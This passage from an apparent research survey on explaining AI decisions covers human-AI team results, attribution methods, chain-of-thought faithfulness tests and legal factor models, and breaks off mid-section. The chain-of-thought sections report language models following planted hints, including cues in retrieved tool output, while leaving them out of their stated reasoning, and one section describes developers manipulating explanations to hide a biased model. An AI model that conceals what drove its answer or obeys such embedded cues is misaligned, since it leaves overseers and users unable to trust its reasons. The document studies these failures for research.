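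To support their argument, Fok and Weld classified 29 results from published experiments by whether the explanation allowed verification and whether people with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. In the five where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people with the AI outperformed both. In 21 of the other 24, which included pretrial detention and sepsis treatment, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but they also did so without explanations. Because the results were already public when Fok and Weld classified them, hindsight may have influenced what they counted as verifiable.

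Beating both is also a demanding standard, because explanations could help doctors reject more bad advice even if the doctors still did worse than the AI alone. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two experiments, one in which people judged whether texts were deceptive and one in which they judged whether texts were positive. It estimates that ideal use of the explanations could raise accuracy by roughly 10% and 15% over the AI's prediction alone, mostly by helping people use information already in the text. In the deception experiment, where people had judged poorly without help, all three kinds of explanation actually improved their judgments.

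The emphasis on verification makes faithfulness less important for a single decision. According to Fok and Weld, an explanation's usefulness depends on whether it lets the reader confirm the answer, not on whether it describes the model faithfully. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) also want verification in place of after-the-fact explanations of opaque models, but by verification they mean having qualified experts test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. Such tests could establish a system's overall accuracy, but they wouldn't help a doctor judge a single verdict.

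### Results across many experiments

Three recent meta-analyses each pool the results of many experiments. They express differences in standard deviations so that experiments with different tasks and scoring systems can be compared. A difference of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of people or AI alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54.

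In one set of experiments in the pool, an AI was 73% accurate both at detecting fake hotel reviews and at classifying pictures of birds. People were 55% accurate on the reviews and 81% on the birds. People and the AI together scored 69% on the reviews, less than the AI alone, and 90% on the birds, more than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This fits the requirement that a reader must know enough to evaluate the factors, although the analysis can't establish why the results differed.

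Vaccaro and colleagues found that explaining the AI's advice made no significant difference, and they recommended that researchers put less emphasis on explanations. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because it mostly comes from comparisons between separate experiments, which also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. Explanations might help in some settings and harm in others, and the average would hide both effects.

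In a later analysis of generative AI, *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and summarise 420 papers. As in the earlier analysis, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people or AI alone, by 0.35. Unlike in the earlier analysis, the gain over people alone was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation. But the comparison group had no AI, so the result doesn't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the advice. The researchers also tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and they treat the finding as exploratory.

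The most direct evidence comes from *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), which compared people who received advice with explanations to people who received the same kind of advice without them. It included only experiments that assigned each participant to a single condition. Across 7,706 participants, explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations. If scores are normally distributed, a randomly chosen person with explanations would outscore one without them about 52.5% of the time.

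Even that gain may be an overestimate, since it was 0.05 and not statistically significant in studies with a low risk of bias, compared with 0.28 in those with a high risk. Haag found no significant difference between feature attributions, counterfactuals and explanations based on similar examples. The analysis covered only these types, so it provides little evidence about written rationales. It also measured only the share of correct decisions, so it can't show whether correction and resistance rates moved in opposite directions.

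## Factor explanations computed from statistical models

Haag compared feature attributions and counterfactuals, which software calculates from a trained model. Some models don't need this extra step because their arithmetic already shows the factors.

### Points scores and additive models

A reader can follow every step of the calculation in a points score like the PSA. Experts can choose the points, or an algorithm can learn them from data. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) includes a learned five-line score that predicts arrest within three years of release. Two or more prior arrests add a point, being 18 to 24 at release adds a point, and being 40 or older subtracts one. A 20-year-old with two prior arrests scores 2, a predicted risk of 73.1%, if neither arrest was for breaking a local ordinance, which has its own line. A 45-year-old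 with the same record scores 0, a predicted risk of 26.9%.

An additive model replaces the points with curves:

log-odds of death = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

An additive model predicts the log-odds of an outcome (the logarithm of its odds) by adding a contribution from each feature, such as age, to a baseline. The algorithm learns a curve for each feature that gives its contribution at every value. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, built a model of this kind from the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, to help hospitals decide whom to admit. Its baseline is about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk of death. Being 86 adds 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5 °C adds about 1. For a patient with both, whose other features contribute nothing, the total is about −0.85, or a 30% risk.

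A doctor can look at the curve for each feature or, for a single patient, at a list of contributions sorted by size. The model also has ten terms for pairs of features, shown as small coloured grids. This readable model was slightly more accurate than a random forest, an unreadable model that combines many decision trees. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it assigned the higher risk to the one who died 85.7% of the time, compared with 84.6% for the random forest.

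### The asthma error

In the mid-1990s, an earlier project compared several kinds of model on pneumonia records. Neural networks were the most accurate, but a system that learned readable rules produced a surprising rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatic patients the care that lowered their risk.

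The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned to predict a lower risk for patients with asthma. They knew ways to correct this pattern, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what other dangerous patterns were inside. They chose logistic regression, a simple additive model in which they could change the weight on asthma directly. Two decades later, a model built by Caruana and colleagues learned the asthma pattern again. Its curves also showed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the earlier project had not recognised as a problem. An expert can correct such a pattern by setting the model's term for that condition to zero or redrawing its curve.

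Asthma is the classic example of a visible factor exposing an error, but developers found the error by inspecting whole models, and a clinician handling one case might have missed it. To show how their method explains individual predictions, Caruana and colleagues used a second model, which predicted hospital readmission, and listed the six of its 4,456 terms that most raised each patient's risk. A similar list from the first model would have left out asthma, because asthma lowered the predicted risk.

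Whether the asthma term is an error also depends on what the model is for. In lecture slides, Caruana (2022) describes the unrepaired model as good for health insurers but in need of repair before anyone uses it to make treatment decisions. An insurer wants to know how many asthmatic patients will die under the care they usually receive, while a doctor deciding whether to provide that care needs to know what would happen without it.

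### Shapley values

A neural network has no separate term for each feature, so an attribution method works out each feature's share of the output by running the model on altered inputs. Suppose a model scores emails from 0 to 1 for phishing, and it gives 0.9 to an email that comes from a newly registered domain and asks for a password. It gives 0.4 to an email with only the new domain, 0.3 to one with only the password request, and 0.1 to one with neither.

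The two features together raise the score by 0.8, but each feature's contribution depends on which one the calculation adds first. Shapley values, which come from game theory, average each feature's contribution over every possible order.

| Order | New sender domain | Password request |
|---|---|---|
| Domain first | 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 |
| Password request first | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 |
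| Average | 0.45 | 0.35 |

For a model with d features, the share of feature j is:

φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of the other features, and v(S) is the score when only the features in S are present. The fraction with factorials is the proportion of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before j. With two features, this fraction is always one half.

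The analyst sees two bars, 0.45 for the new domain and 0.35 for the password request, which add up to the rise of 0.8 from the baseline score of 0.1. The bars don't show that the features interact. Alone, the new domain adds 0.3 and the password request adds 0.2. The other 0.3 appears only when both are present, and the method splits it equally between them. A different model with the same baseline, which scored 0.55 with the new domain alone and 0.45 with the password request alone, could produce the same bars without any interaction. If the analyst discovers that the domain is ten years old, the corrected score is 0.3 in the original model and 0.45 in the alternative, but the analyst can't determine from the bars which score is correct.

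An exact calculation needs a score for every combination of features, and the 46 features in the pneumonia data have about 70 trillion combinations. SHAP, the best-known family of these methods, therefore has a general version that samples combinations and a faster one for models made of decision trees. SHAP also has to define what it means for a feature to be absent, since every email has a sender domain of some age. It usually fills in values from a background set of other emails and averages the resulting scores. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) explains that for an additive model, this procedure returns each feature's own term minus that term's average.

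### LIME, heatmaps and counterfactuals

LIME also starts with a model and a single case. It makes many altered copies of the case, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear formula to the scores, giving more weight to copies that more closely resemble the original. The reader sees the formula's largest coefficients. In the phishing example, a simplified LIME might give a copy with one feature removed half the weight of the original, and a copy with both removed a quarter. The coefficients would then be 0.50 for the domain and 0.40 for the password request. They add up to 0.90, although the score rose by only 0.80.

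When a case has many features, LIME generates its altered copies of that case at random. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that small changes in this sampling can produce different explanations for the same patient.

In a heatmap, the features are the pixels of an image. The simplest version calculates how much the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, and colours the pixels accordingly. This can make decisive evidence look irrelevant, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) show in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. If a score equals 1 − e^(−5x), it rises from 0 to 0.993 as x goes from 0 to 1, but the slope at x = 1 is only 0.034. Integrated Gradients adds up the slopes along the path from a baseline, such as a black image, and recovers the full 0.993. Grad-CAM, which is common in medical imaging, uses the network's internal activation maps.

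Rudin objects that a heatmap shows which parts of an image a network uses, but not how it uses them. In one example, the heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same on a photograph of a dog. A doctor who sees colour over the lower right lung can't tell from it whether the network has treated the patch as consolidation or as a scar. A heatmap is more useful when the network is using the wrong part of the image. Researchers found that one X-ray model had been using the word "portable" in the image, which identified the equipment, and Rudin accepts that even an explanation computed afterwards would have revealed this.

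To produce a counterfactual explanation, software searches for the smallest change to the input that would reverse the verdict. If the phishing model flags emails that score above 0.5, removing either feature is enough, since the score falls to 0.4 or 0.3. The software might show only one of these changes, such as "This email would not have been flagged if the sender's domain had been older." The analyst would then not learn that the flag also depended on the password request. Günther and colleagues add that practical search methods don't guarantee finding the smallest change.

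All these methods describe the model, not the cause of the event. A share of 0.45 for the new domain means that the domain raised the score, not that it made the email malicious or is strong evidence of an attack. Afroogh and colleagues point out that attributions can highlight variables with no statistical relationship to the outcome. For example, if a hospital's portable thermometers read half a degree too high, a model can use the type of thermometer to correct the temperature, even though the type has nothing to do with pneumonia. An attribution might then list "portable thermometer" as a factor against pneumonia, which would describe the model accurately but confuse a doctor.

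### Disagreement between explanations

The same phishing score can produce quite different explanations:

| Calculation | New sender domain | Password request |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, compared with emails that have neither feature | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Shapley values, compared with emails of which half have a new domain | 0.225 | 0.425 |
| Simplified LIME | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Drop in score when one feature is removed | 0.60 | 0.50 |

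All of these figures are calculated correctly. The password request ranks above the new domain in the second row because new domains are common in that comparison group, so having one distinguishes this email less. An analyst who sees only one row can't know that another choice of comparison group would have reversed the order. Sarpong and Commey therefore want researchers to report such choices alongside any attribution.

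In practice, explanation methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. *XALIGN* (2026) reports that two versions of SHAP and LIME sometimes disagree even on whether a feature counts for or against a prediction. It recommends treating disagreement as a warning to investigate before acting, since methods may disagree where features interact or the model has seen little data. This only works if someone computes several explanations and has time to compare them.

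An explanation can depend as much on the type of model as on the method used to explain it. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applied SHAP to different types of model that made the same predictions and found that the attributions differed. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that when features are correlated, no ranking of their overall importance to a model can at once be faithful to the model, stable when developers retrain it, and complete (ranking every feature).

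If temperature and C-reactive protein carry almost the same information about inflammation, one round of training may produce a model that relies mainly on temperature, and another may produce an equally good model that relies mainly on the protein. A ranking of features by importance must therefore change between the two models to be faithful to both. A ranking that stays the same is wrong about at least one model, and a ranking that declares a tie is incomplete because it leaves the order undecided. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They propose averaging the attributions from at least 25 models and reporting ties where features are interchangeable, but the result describes the group of models rather than the one a hospital uses.

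### Insensitive heatmaps and manipulation

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues devised a simple test for heatmaps. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, which destroys what it has learned, and checked whether its heatmaps changed. A heatmap that stays much the same can't be explaining the trained network, and may just be tracing the edges in the image. In the summary by Sarpong and Commey, two older methods, guided backpropagation and deconvolution, fail. Plain gradients and Integrated Gradients pass, and the results for Grad-CAM depend on the version. Passing shows that a heatmap depends on the model, but doesn't show that it is accurate or useful.

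Developers can also manipulate explanations. SHAP and LIME run the model on artificial inputs, some of which never occur in reality. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) cites a demonstration that someone can make a biased model behave differently on the artificial inputs, so that its explanations look innocent. For image models, Sarpong and Commey cite evidence that an attacker can produce almost any heatmap while barely changing the prediction.

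The phishing example shows why this is possible. Suppose that in real emails, new domains and password requests always occur together or not at all. The scores of 0.4 and 0.3 are then for emails that don't exist, because they have only one of the two features, and the vendor can change these scores without affecting any real verdict. If the vendor sets them to 0.1 for the domain alone and 0.9 for the password request alone, the Shapley shares become 0 and 0.8, and the domain disappears from the explanation. Günther and colleagues prove a general version of this result for features that always vary together. An auditor who checks only the model's accuracy on real cases would not notice the change.

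### Impossibility results

People often read an attribution as a guide to how the score would change if the case were slightly different. If a patient's temperature has a positive attribution, for example, they infer that a higher temperature would raise the score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that this inference can be no better than guessing. Their theorem covers methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, that have two properties. The attributions add up to the difference between the score and its baseline, and in a purely additive model each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's term.

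Suppose a model gives a risk of 0.1 at a normal temperature, 0.5 at 39.5 °C and 0.4 at 40.5 °C. For a patient at 40.5 °C who otherwise matches the baseline, temperature gets a share of +0.3, because the risk is 0.3 higher than at a normal temperature. But the risk is falling at 40.5 °C, so a slightly higher temperature could lower it further. The share doesn't show how a small change in temperature would affect the risk.

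Bilodeau and colleagues show that in a sufficiently flexible class of models, such as neural networks, a factor's attribution can take any value whatever the model's behaviour near the patient. In the worst case, someone who uses only the attribution to judge whether the score rises or falls as the factor increases does no better than a coin flip, because their success rates on rising and falling scores add up to at most 100%. The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, and it leaves open whether real training produces models with this problem.

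The researchers trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image-based. They tested whether attributions showed which way a feature moved the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, probably because they describe the model's behavior near the case being explained. On images, no method clearly beat guessing.

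An alternative is to run the model on many altered versions of the case and look at the results directly. With ten features, this can take about 20,000 runs if the aim is to detect more than 90% of the models that respond to a small change. The two-feature phishing model needs only four runs, and an analyst who saw all four scores would know exactly how the score changes if the domain turns out to be old.

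More recently, Günther and colleagues extend the problem to other methods. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some of the ways the model might treat other cases. They prove that SHAP is uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth but informative about trees of limited depth, and find similar divides for gradients and counterfactuals. They suspect that explanations of single cases can be consistently useful only when the model is simple, and suggest supplementing them with information about how stable the model is.

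These theorems concern only what an explanation reveals about the model, and a professional might also use it for other purposes. A doctor who sees "temperature 40.5 °C" listed as a factor can still discover that a nurse mistyped it. However, the doctor can't calculate the corrected risk by subtracting temperature's share, and should instead enter the right value and run the model again.

### Rudin's case for readable models

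Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions should use readable models rather than opaque ones explained afterwards. Rudin argues that an explanation computed afterwards can't be completely faithful, because it would then be identical to the model and nobody would need the original. If it matches the model 90% of the time, the user doesn't know which explanations fall in the other 10%. An explanation can also match the model's predictions while naming the wrong factors. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, with a formula that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through age and criminal history, which correlate with race.

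On data in tables with meaningful columns, simple and complex models often perform about equally well, so Rudin disputes the usual defence that unreadable models are more accurate on such data. COMPAS requires more than 130 inputs, but on data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules using age, sex and prior offences predicted arrest just as accurately. Long forms are also more likely to contain mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one. A readable model also lets a judge see which factors have been left out. COMPAS doesn't consider the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin suspects many judges don't know this.

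Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black-box model when an equally accurate interpretable one exists. A weaker version would require vendors to report how accurate interpretable alternatives are. Rudin accepts that interpretable models can take more expertise and computing time to build. She also accepts that interpretability is much harder to define for images, which makes the proposal easier to apply to bail decisions than to chest X-rays.

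*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) responds that an explanation can be useful without reproducing a model's reasoning. Scientists learn from idealised models they know to be false, and doctors rely on colleagues whose stated reasons may not match how they reached a judgement. Hatherley and colleagues also cite experiments in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change and helped radiologists read X-rays more accurately. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) similarly argues that explanations of single cases can add to understanding of the whole model, provided researchers validate them systematically.

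Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge a limit to the comparison with human reasons. If a manager cites lack of money when rejecting a proposal but really fears losing influence, finding the money won't change the decision. Similarly, a doctor who corrects a factor that the model never used won't change its output. Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong is also too strong. The shares of 0.45 and 0.35 in the phishing example are exact, but they reduce four scores to two numbers and leave out the interaction. Rudin's own suggested term, "summaries of predictions", describes them better.

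Readable models don't solve every problem either. The asthma error occurred in readable models, and someone still had to notice it and know enough medicine to question it. Caraker and colleagues' result about correlated features also applies to Lasso, a method that produces short, readable formulas. When two features carry similar information, Lasso tends to keep one and drop the other, and retraining can reverse the choice. A hospital's pneumonia score might therefore list fever this year and C-reactive protein the next, and each list would exactly describe the model in use.

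## Written reasons from language models

Attributions and counterfactuals come from calculations on a model's scores. A language model can instead give its reasons in prose, as the phishing agent did. It generates them like any other text, one word or part of a word at a time, based on the text so far. This process does not ensure that the reasons match whatever produced the verdict. How much they reveal depends partly on when the model wrote them and whether it was explaining its own verdict.

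### Three origins of a written rationale

Leading models now usually write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. They generate the answer from text that includes those steps, so the steps can affect the answer. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) describe three ways this reasoning can still mislead a reader, each of which needs its own test.

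| How the reasoning misleads | How researchers test for it |
|---|---|
| The question alone already determines the answer, and the steps only justify it | Add something to the question that changes the answer, and see whether the steps mention it |
| The model needs the extra computation that comes with writing more text, but the words don't describe that computation | Delete or alter steps, and see whether performance falls as expected |
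| The exact wording carries information that people can't see | Reword the steps without changing their meaning, and see whether performance falls |

If the model answers first and justifies the answer afterwards, the justification can't have influenced the answer. It may still cite the facts that mattered, because the same model generates both from the same case. But the model will usually produce a justification for a wrong answer too.

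A language model can also describe another model's output. Given the Shapley values from the phishing example, it might write that the new domain is the main reason for the alert. This sentence is easier to read than two bars but contains no more information about the phishing model. The language model may also add a reason that the phishing model never used, such as urgent wording.

### The hint test

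The standard test of faithfulness goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. These features changed the models' answers, but the stated reasoning never mentioned them.

In the usual version of the test, a researcher asks a model a question, then repeats it with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the researcher checks whether its reasons mention the hint. The acknowledgement rate is the share of switched answers whose reasons mention it.

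In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) ran the test on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. One question in their materials is about a six-month-old boy with repeated bacterial infections, light skin and silver hair, whose white blood cells contain large bubbles full of microbes. The right answer is option A, Chediak-Higashi syndrome, an inherited immune disorder that also reduces pigment. Option B, a type of leukocyte adhesion deficiency, would explain the infections but not the hair.

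Suppose a model answers A to a medical question, and a researcher asks again with the line "Hint: The correct answer is option B." If the model now answers B, a faithful rationale would mention the hint. An unfaithful one might give only a true statement that sounds like medical reasoning, such as that repeated bacterial infections in an infant point to a defect in the white blood cells.

Over the whole set of questions, wrong hints had a large effect:

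| Model | Chose the wrong hinted answer | Fall in accuracy | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 points | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 69 points | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 points | Almost never |

Afolabi and colleagues accept that it isn't surprising for models trained to follow instructions to follow such a blunt hint. The models' failure to mention the hint in their explanations is more worrying, although the researchers searched for set phrases and may have missed some subtle acknowledgements. Claude was more open about the hint but no better at resisting it, and still chose the wrong hinted answer in 80% of cases.

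A real patient file can contain similar hints. If a referral letter reads "suspected pneumonia" and a model adopts that diagnosis but cites only the fever and the X-ray, the doctor may mistake the model's answer for an independent second opinion.

### Acknowledgement rates since 2025

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by researchers at Anthropic, applied the test to models trained to reason at length. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints in 25% of the cases where they had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so a detailed account is not necessarily a faithful one. When further training led models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

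Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models (models that anyone can download), using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. In the roughly 10,000 cases where a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged it 70% of the time on average. Rates for individual models ranged from 40% to 90%. Rates also varied by kind of hint, from 79% for hints attributed to a stolen answer key to 54% for those attributed to a Stanford professor and 36% for those attributed to the model's own choice in an earlier conversation.

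These figures don't show that models became more faithful between the two studies. DeepSeek-R1 appears in both, and its rate was 75% in Young's, possibly because the hints were more explicit, the criteria were broader or the developer had updated the model. The rate also depends on how responses are graded. When Young had one language model grade all the responses, the overall rate was 70%. With a keyword search backed by a panel of three other models, it was 83%, and Qwen3.5-27B moved from seventh place to first.

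Users often never see the reasoning examined in these tests. In Young's study, a keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 88% of the private reasoning but only 29% of the visible answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that in 55% of 10,506 such cases, the private reasoning mentioned the hint but the visible answer did not. A doctor who reads only the visible answer would therefore miss many influences that are mentioned in the private reasoning.

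In a workplace, the hint may also come from a document the software retrieves. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models questions on contested subjects, such as a county's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with a cue to the user's own views. The cue was either in the user's message or in material a software tool returned. All 15 models were less likely to record in their reasoning a decision to tailor the answer when the same wording came from the tool. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. The models were also less likely to record such a decision when they had to infer the user's views from raw material such as emails. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close the gap.

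The email that the phishing agent is judging could contain a similar cue, such as a line claiming that a security scan found the message safe. If that line changed the verdict, an analyst would want to see it in the rationale.

Evidence on the newest commercial models comes mostly from their developers. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its audits, though less in more powerful models. They also found that no leading developer publishes results for all three problems in their framework, and that developers' methods differ too much for direct comparison.

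### Unfaithful or incomplete

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that an explanation that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because a short text can't describe everything that happens in a large network. They tested three small models, and at least 80% of the explanations were unfaithful by the hint test. But when they replaced one of these explanations entirely with an ellipsis, the answer often changed, in up to 60% of cases for one model and type of hint. In those cases, the explanation had contributed to the answer even though it left out the hint.

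They also generated many explanations for each question. With 16 attempts, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning a professor's hint at least once, while the other two stayed below 50%. Extra attempts made little difference for hints in metadata or visual marks. A doctor normally reads one explanation, so the 90% figure overstates how likely the doctor is to see the hint mentioned. If each explanation has only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 independent explanations will mention it about 89% of the time. For a doctor deciding how far to trust a verdict, an explanation that leaves out the decisive influence is seriously flawed, even if the rest of it is faithful.

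### Removing the cited facts

Another test is to delete a cited fact from the question and ask the model again. If the answer stays the same, the fact apparently wasn't necessary. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* applied this test to six models on 150 medical exam questions, and removing a cited concept changed the answer only 23% of the time. The figure was 21% for correct answers and 40% for incorrect ones. The researchers conclude that models often reach correct answers through shortcuts and then justify them in plausible clinical language.

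Part of this result may have a more innocent explanation, because clear cases usually contain several clues to the same diagnosis. A doctor who relied equally on fever, consolidation and a raised C-reactive protein might still diagnose pneumonia if any one of them were missing, and the test would then count all three as unused. This would also fit the finding that cited concepts mattered least on the easiest questions.

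In the paper's worked example, GPT-4o-mini answered a question about a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. It chose low parathyroid hormone, a sign of DiGeorge syndrome. Removing the small jaw and cleft palate from the case didn't change the answer, but removing the heart defect did. The example also lists DiGeorge syndrome and low parathyroid function among the concepts that drove the answer, but neither is evidence from the case. The first is the model's own conclusion, and the second restates its answer.

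Afolabi and colleagues ran a similar test and found that blacking out the words in the question that supported a reasoning step changed the answer for only about 10% of steps. They also emphasise that blacking out words corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it made right answers wrong. But each model had originally given only 8 to 14 wrong answers, and overall accuracy fell slightly.

### Predicting the model's next answer

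An explanation that fails these tests might still help someone predict the model. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models to make judgements, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain them. A second model then predicted the first model's answer for a similar patient, who differed in at most two recorded features. It made the prediction once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

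(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, for example, the score is 0.05/0.20, or 25%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so their explanations did contain information about how they would behave. A model's explanations of its own answers were also more useful than those written by a different model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This is a reason to be cautious about having one language model explain another's verdicts.

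Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five predictor models got the next answer wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men rather than swerve into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), human participants predicted a language model's answers better and more confidently when they saw its explanations.

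Choosing a larger model may not solve the problem. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could edit a text to change their own verdict on it. Their success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. But Mayne and colleagues found no clear relationship between size and faithfulness among commercial models, and Young found almost no relationship between size and whether models acknowledged hints.

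### Checkable claims and faithful claims

Suppose the hint about the six-month-old boy had pointed to the right diagnosis, and a model copied the diagnosis from the hint but gave the silver hair and the microbe-filled cells as its reasons. Like the remark about the DocuSign link, this rationale would be unfaithful but useful, because a doctor could find both facts in the record and recognise that they fit Chediak-Higashi syndrome.

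A faithful rationale can also lead to the wrong treatment. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 24-year-old woman with a racing heart and poorly controlled asthma. Without access to outside tools, OpenAI's o3 model recommended adenosine on the grounds that it is the standard first treatment for her heart rhythm. That may be why the model chose it, but the rationale left out her asthma, and adenosine can narrow the airways. With tools, the model searched for guidance on adenosine in asthma, cited a 2015 cardiology guideline and recommended verapamil, which was the reference answer.

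The citation gives the physician something to check. The model described asthma as a strict contraindication, and the physician can open the guideline to see whether it is one or only a reason for caution. Free prose such as "the clinical picture favours verapamil" offers nothing to look up. But even an accurate citation settles only part of the question:

| Cited evidence | What the reader can confirm | What remains open |
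|---|---|---|
| A log line showing a sign-in from a new country | The time and place of the recorded sign-in | Whether the employee was travelling |
| An outlined region of an X-ray | A shadow in that region | Whether the shadow is pneumonia or a scar |
| A raised C-reactive protein | The value and date of the test | What caused the inflammation |
| A passage from a guideline | The wording of the recommendation | Whether it applies to this patient |

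Afolabi and colleagues required models to support each reasoning step with an exact quotation from the question. A simple text search can confirm that the quotation appears there, but not that the quoted fact influenced the answer. In their test, blacking out the quotations usually didn't change the answer.

Accurate quotation doesn't prevent omissions either. A model that followed the wrong hint about the boy could quote the description of his repeated infections word for word and leave out his silver hair.

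## Factors in legal reasoning

In court, an opposing lawyer has a strong incentive to point out whatever an argument leaves out. Since the 1980s, researchers in AI and law have written programs that imitate this exchange. These researchers use "factor" only in its narrower legal sense, to mean a pattern of facts that favours one side.

### From dimensions to factors

Kevin Ashley developed HYPO, the first such program, under Edwina Rissland's supervision. HYPO covers US trade-secret disputes, in which a company (the plaintiff) typically accuses a rival or former employee (the defendant) of taking confidential information. It compares cases along 13 dimensions, which are aspects of a case that can favour a side more or less strongly. For example, the more the plaintiff has disclosed to outsiders, the weaker its claim.

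Vincent Aleven's CATO, a 1990s program for teaching law students to argue from cases, replaces HYPO's dimensions with 26 factors, 13 for each side, that are either present or absent. Bench-Capon (2021) explains in *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* that most of HYPO's dimensions had only two values anyway. For example, the bribery dimension favours the plaintiff if the defendant bribed an employee, and otherwise doesn't apply. Security measures are a matter of degree, so CATO has one factor for a plaintiff who took them and an opposing factor for a plaintiff who took none, with neither applying to cases in between.

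The absence of a factor doesn't normally help the other side. CATO does count a lack of security measures in the defendant's favour, because judges had explicitly done so. But it has no factor for a plaintiff who disclosed nothing to outsiders, because its developers found no judge who had treated that as a strength.

### A worked trade-secret case

Suppose a rival obtains a company's secret formula by bribing an employee, and the company sues. The company had taken security measures, but it had also disclosed the information to outsiders, and a chemist could work out the formula by analysing the product. Bench-Capon calls a case with these factors *Bribed* and compares it with two precedents. The numbers come from CATO.

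| Factor | Favours | *Deceived* | *NoMeasures* | *Bribed* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security measures (F6) | Plaintiff | Yes | | Yes |
| Bribed employee (F2) | Plaintiff | | Yes | Yes |
| Deception (F26) | Plaintiff | Yes | | |
| Disclosure to outsiders (F10) | Defendant | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Information obtainable elsewhere (F24) | Defendant | Yes | Yes | |
| Information reverse-engineerable (F16) | Defendant | | | Yes |
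| Winner | | Plaintiff | Defendant | Undecided |

CATO's argument has three steps:

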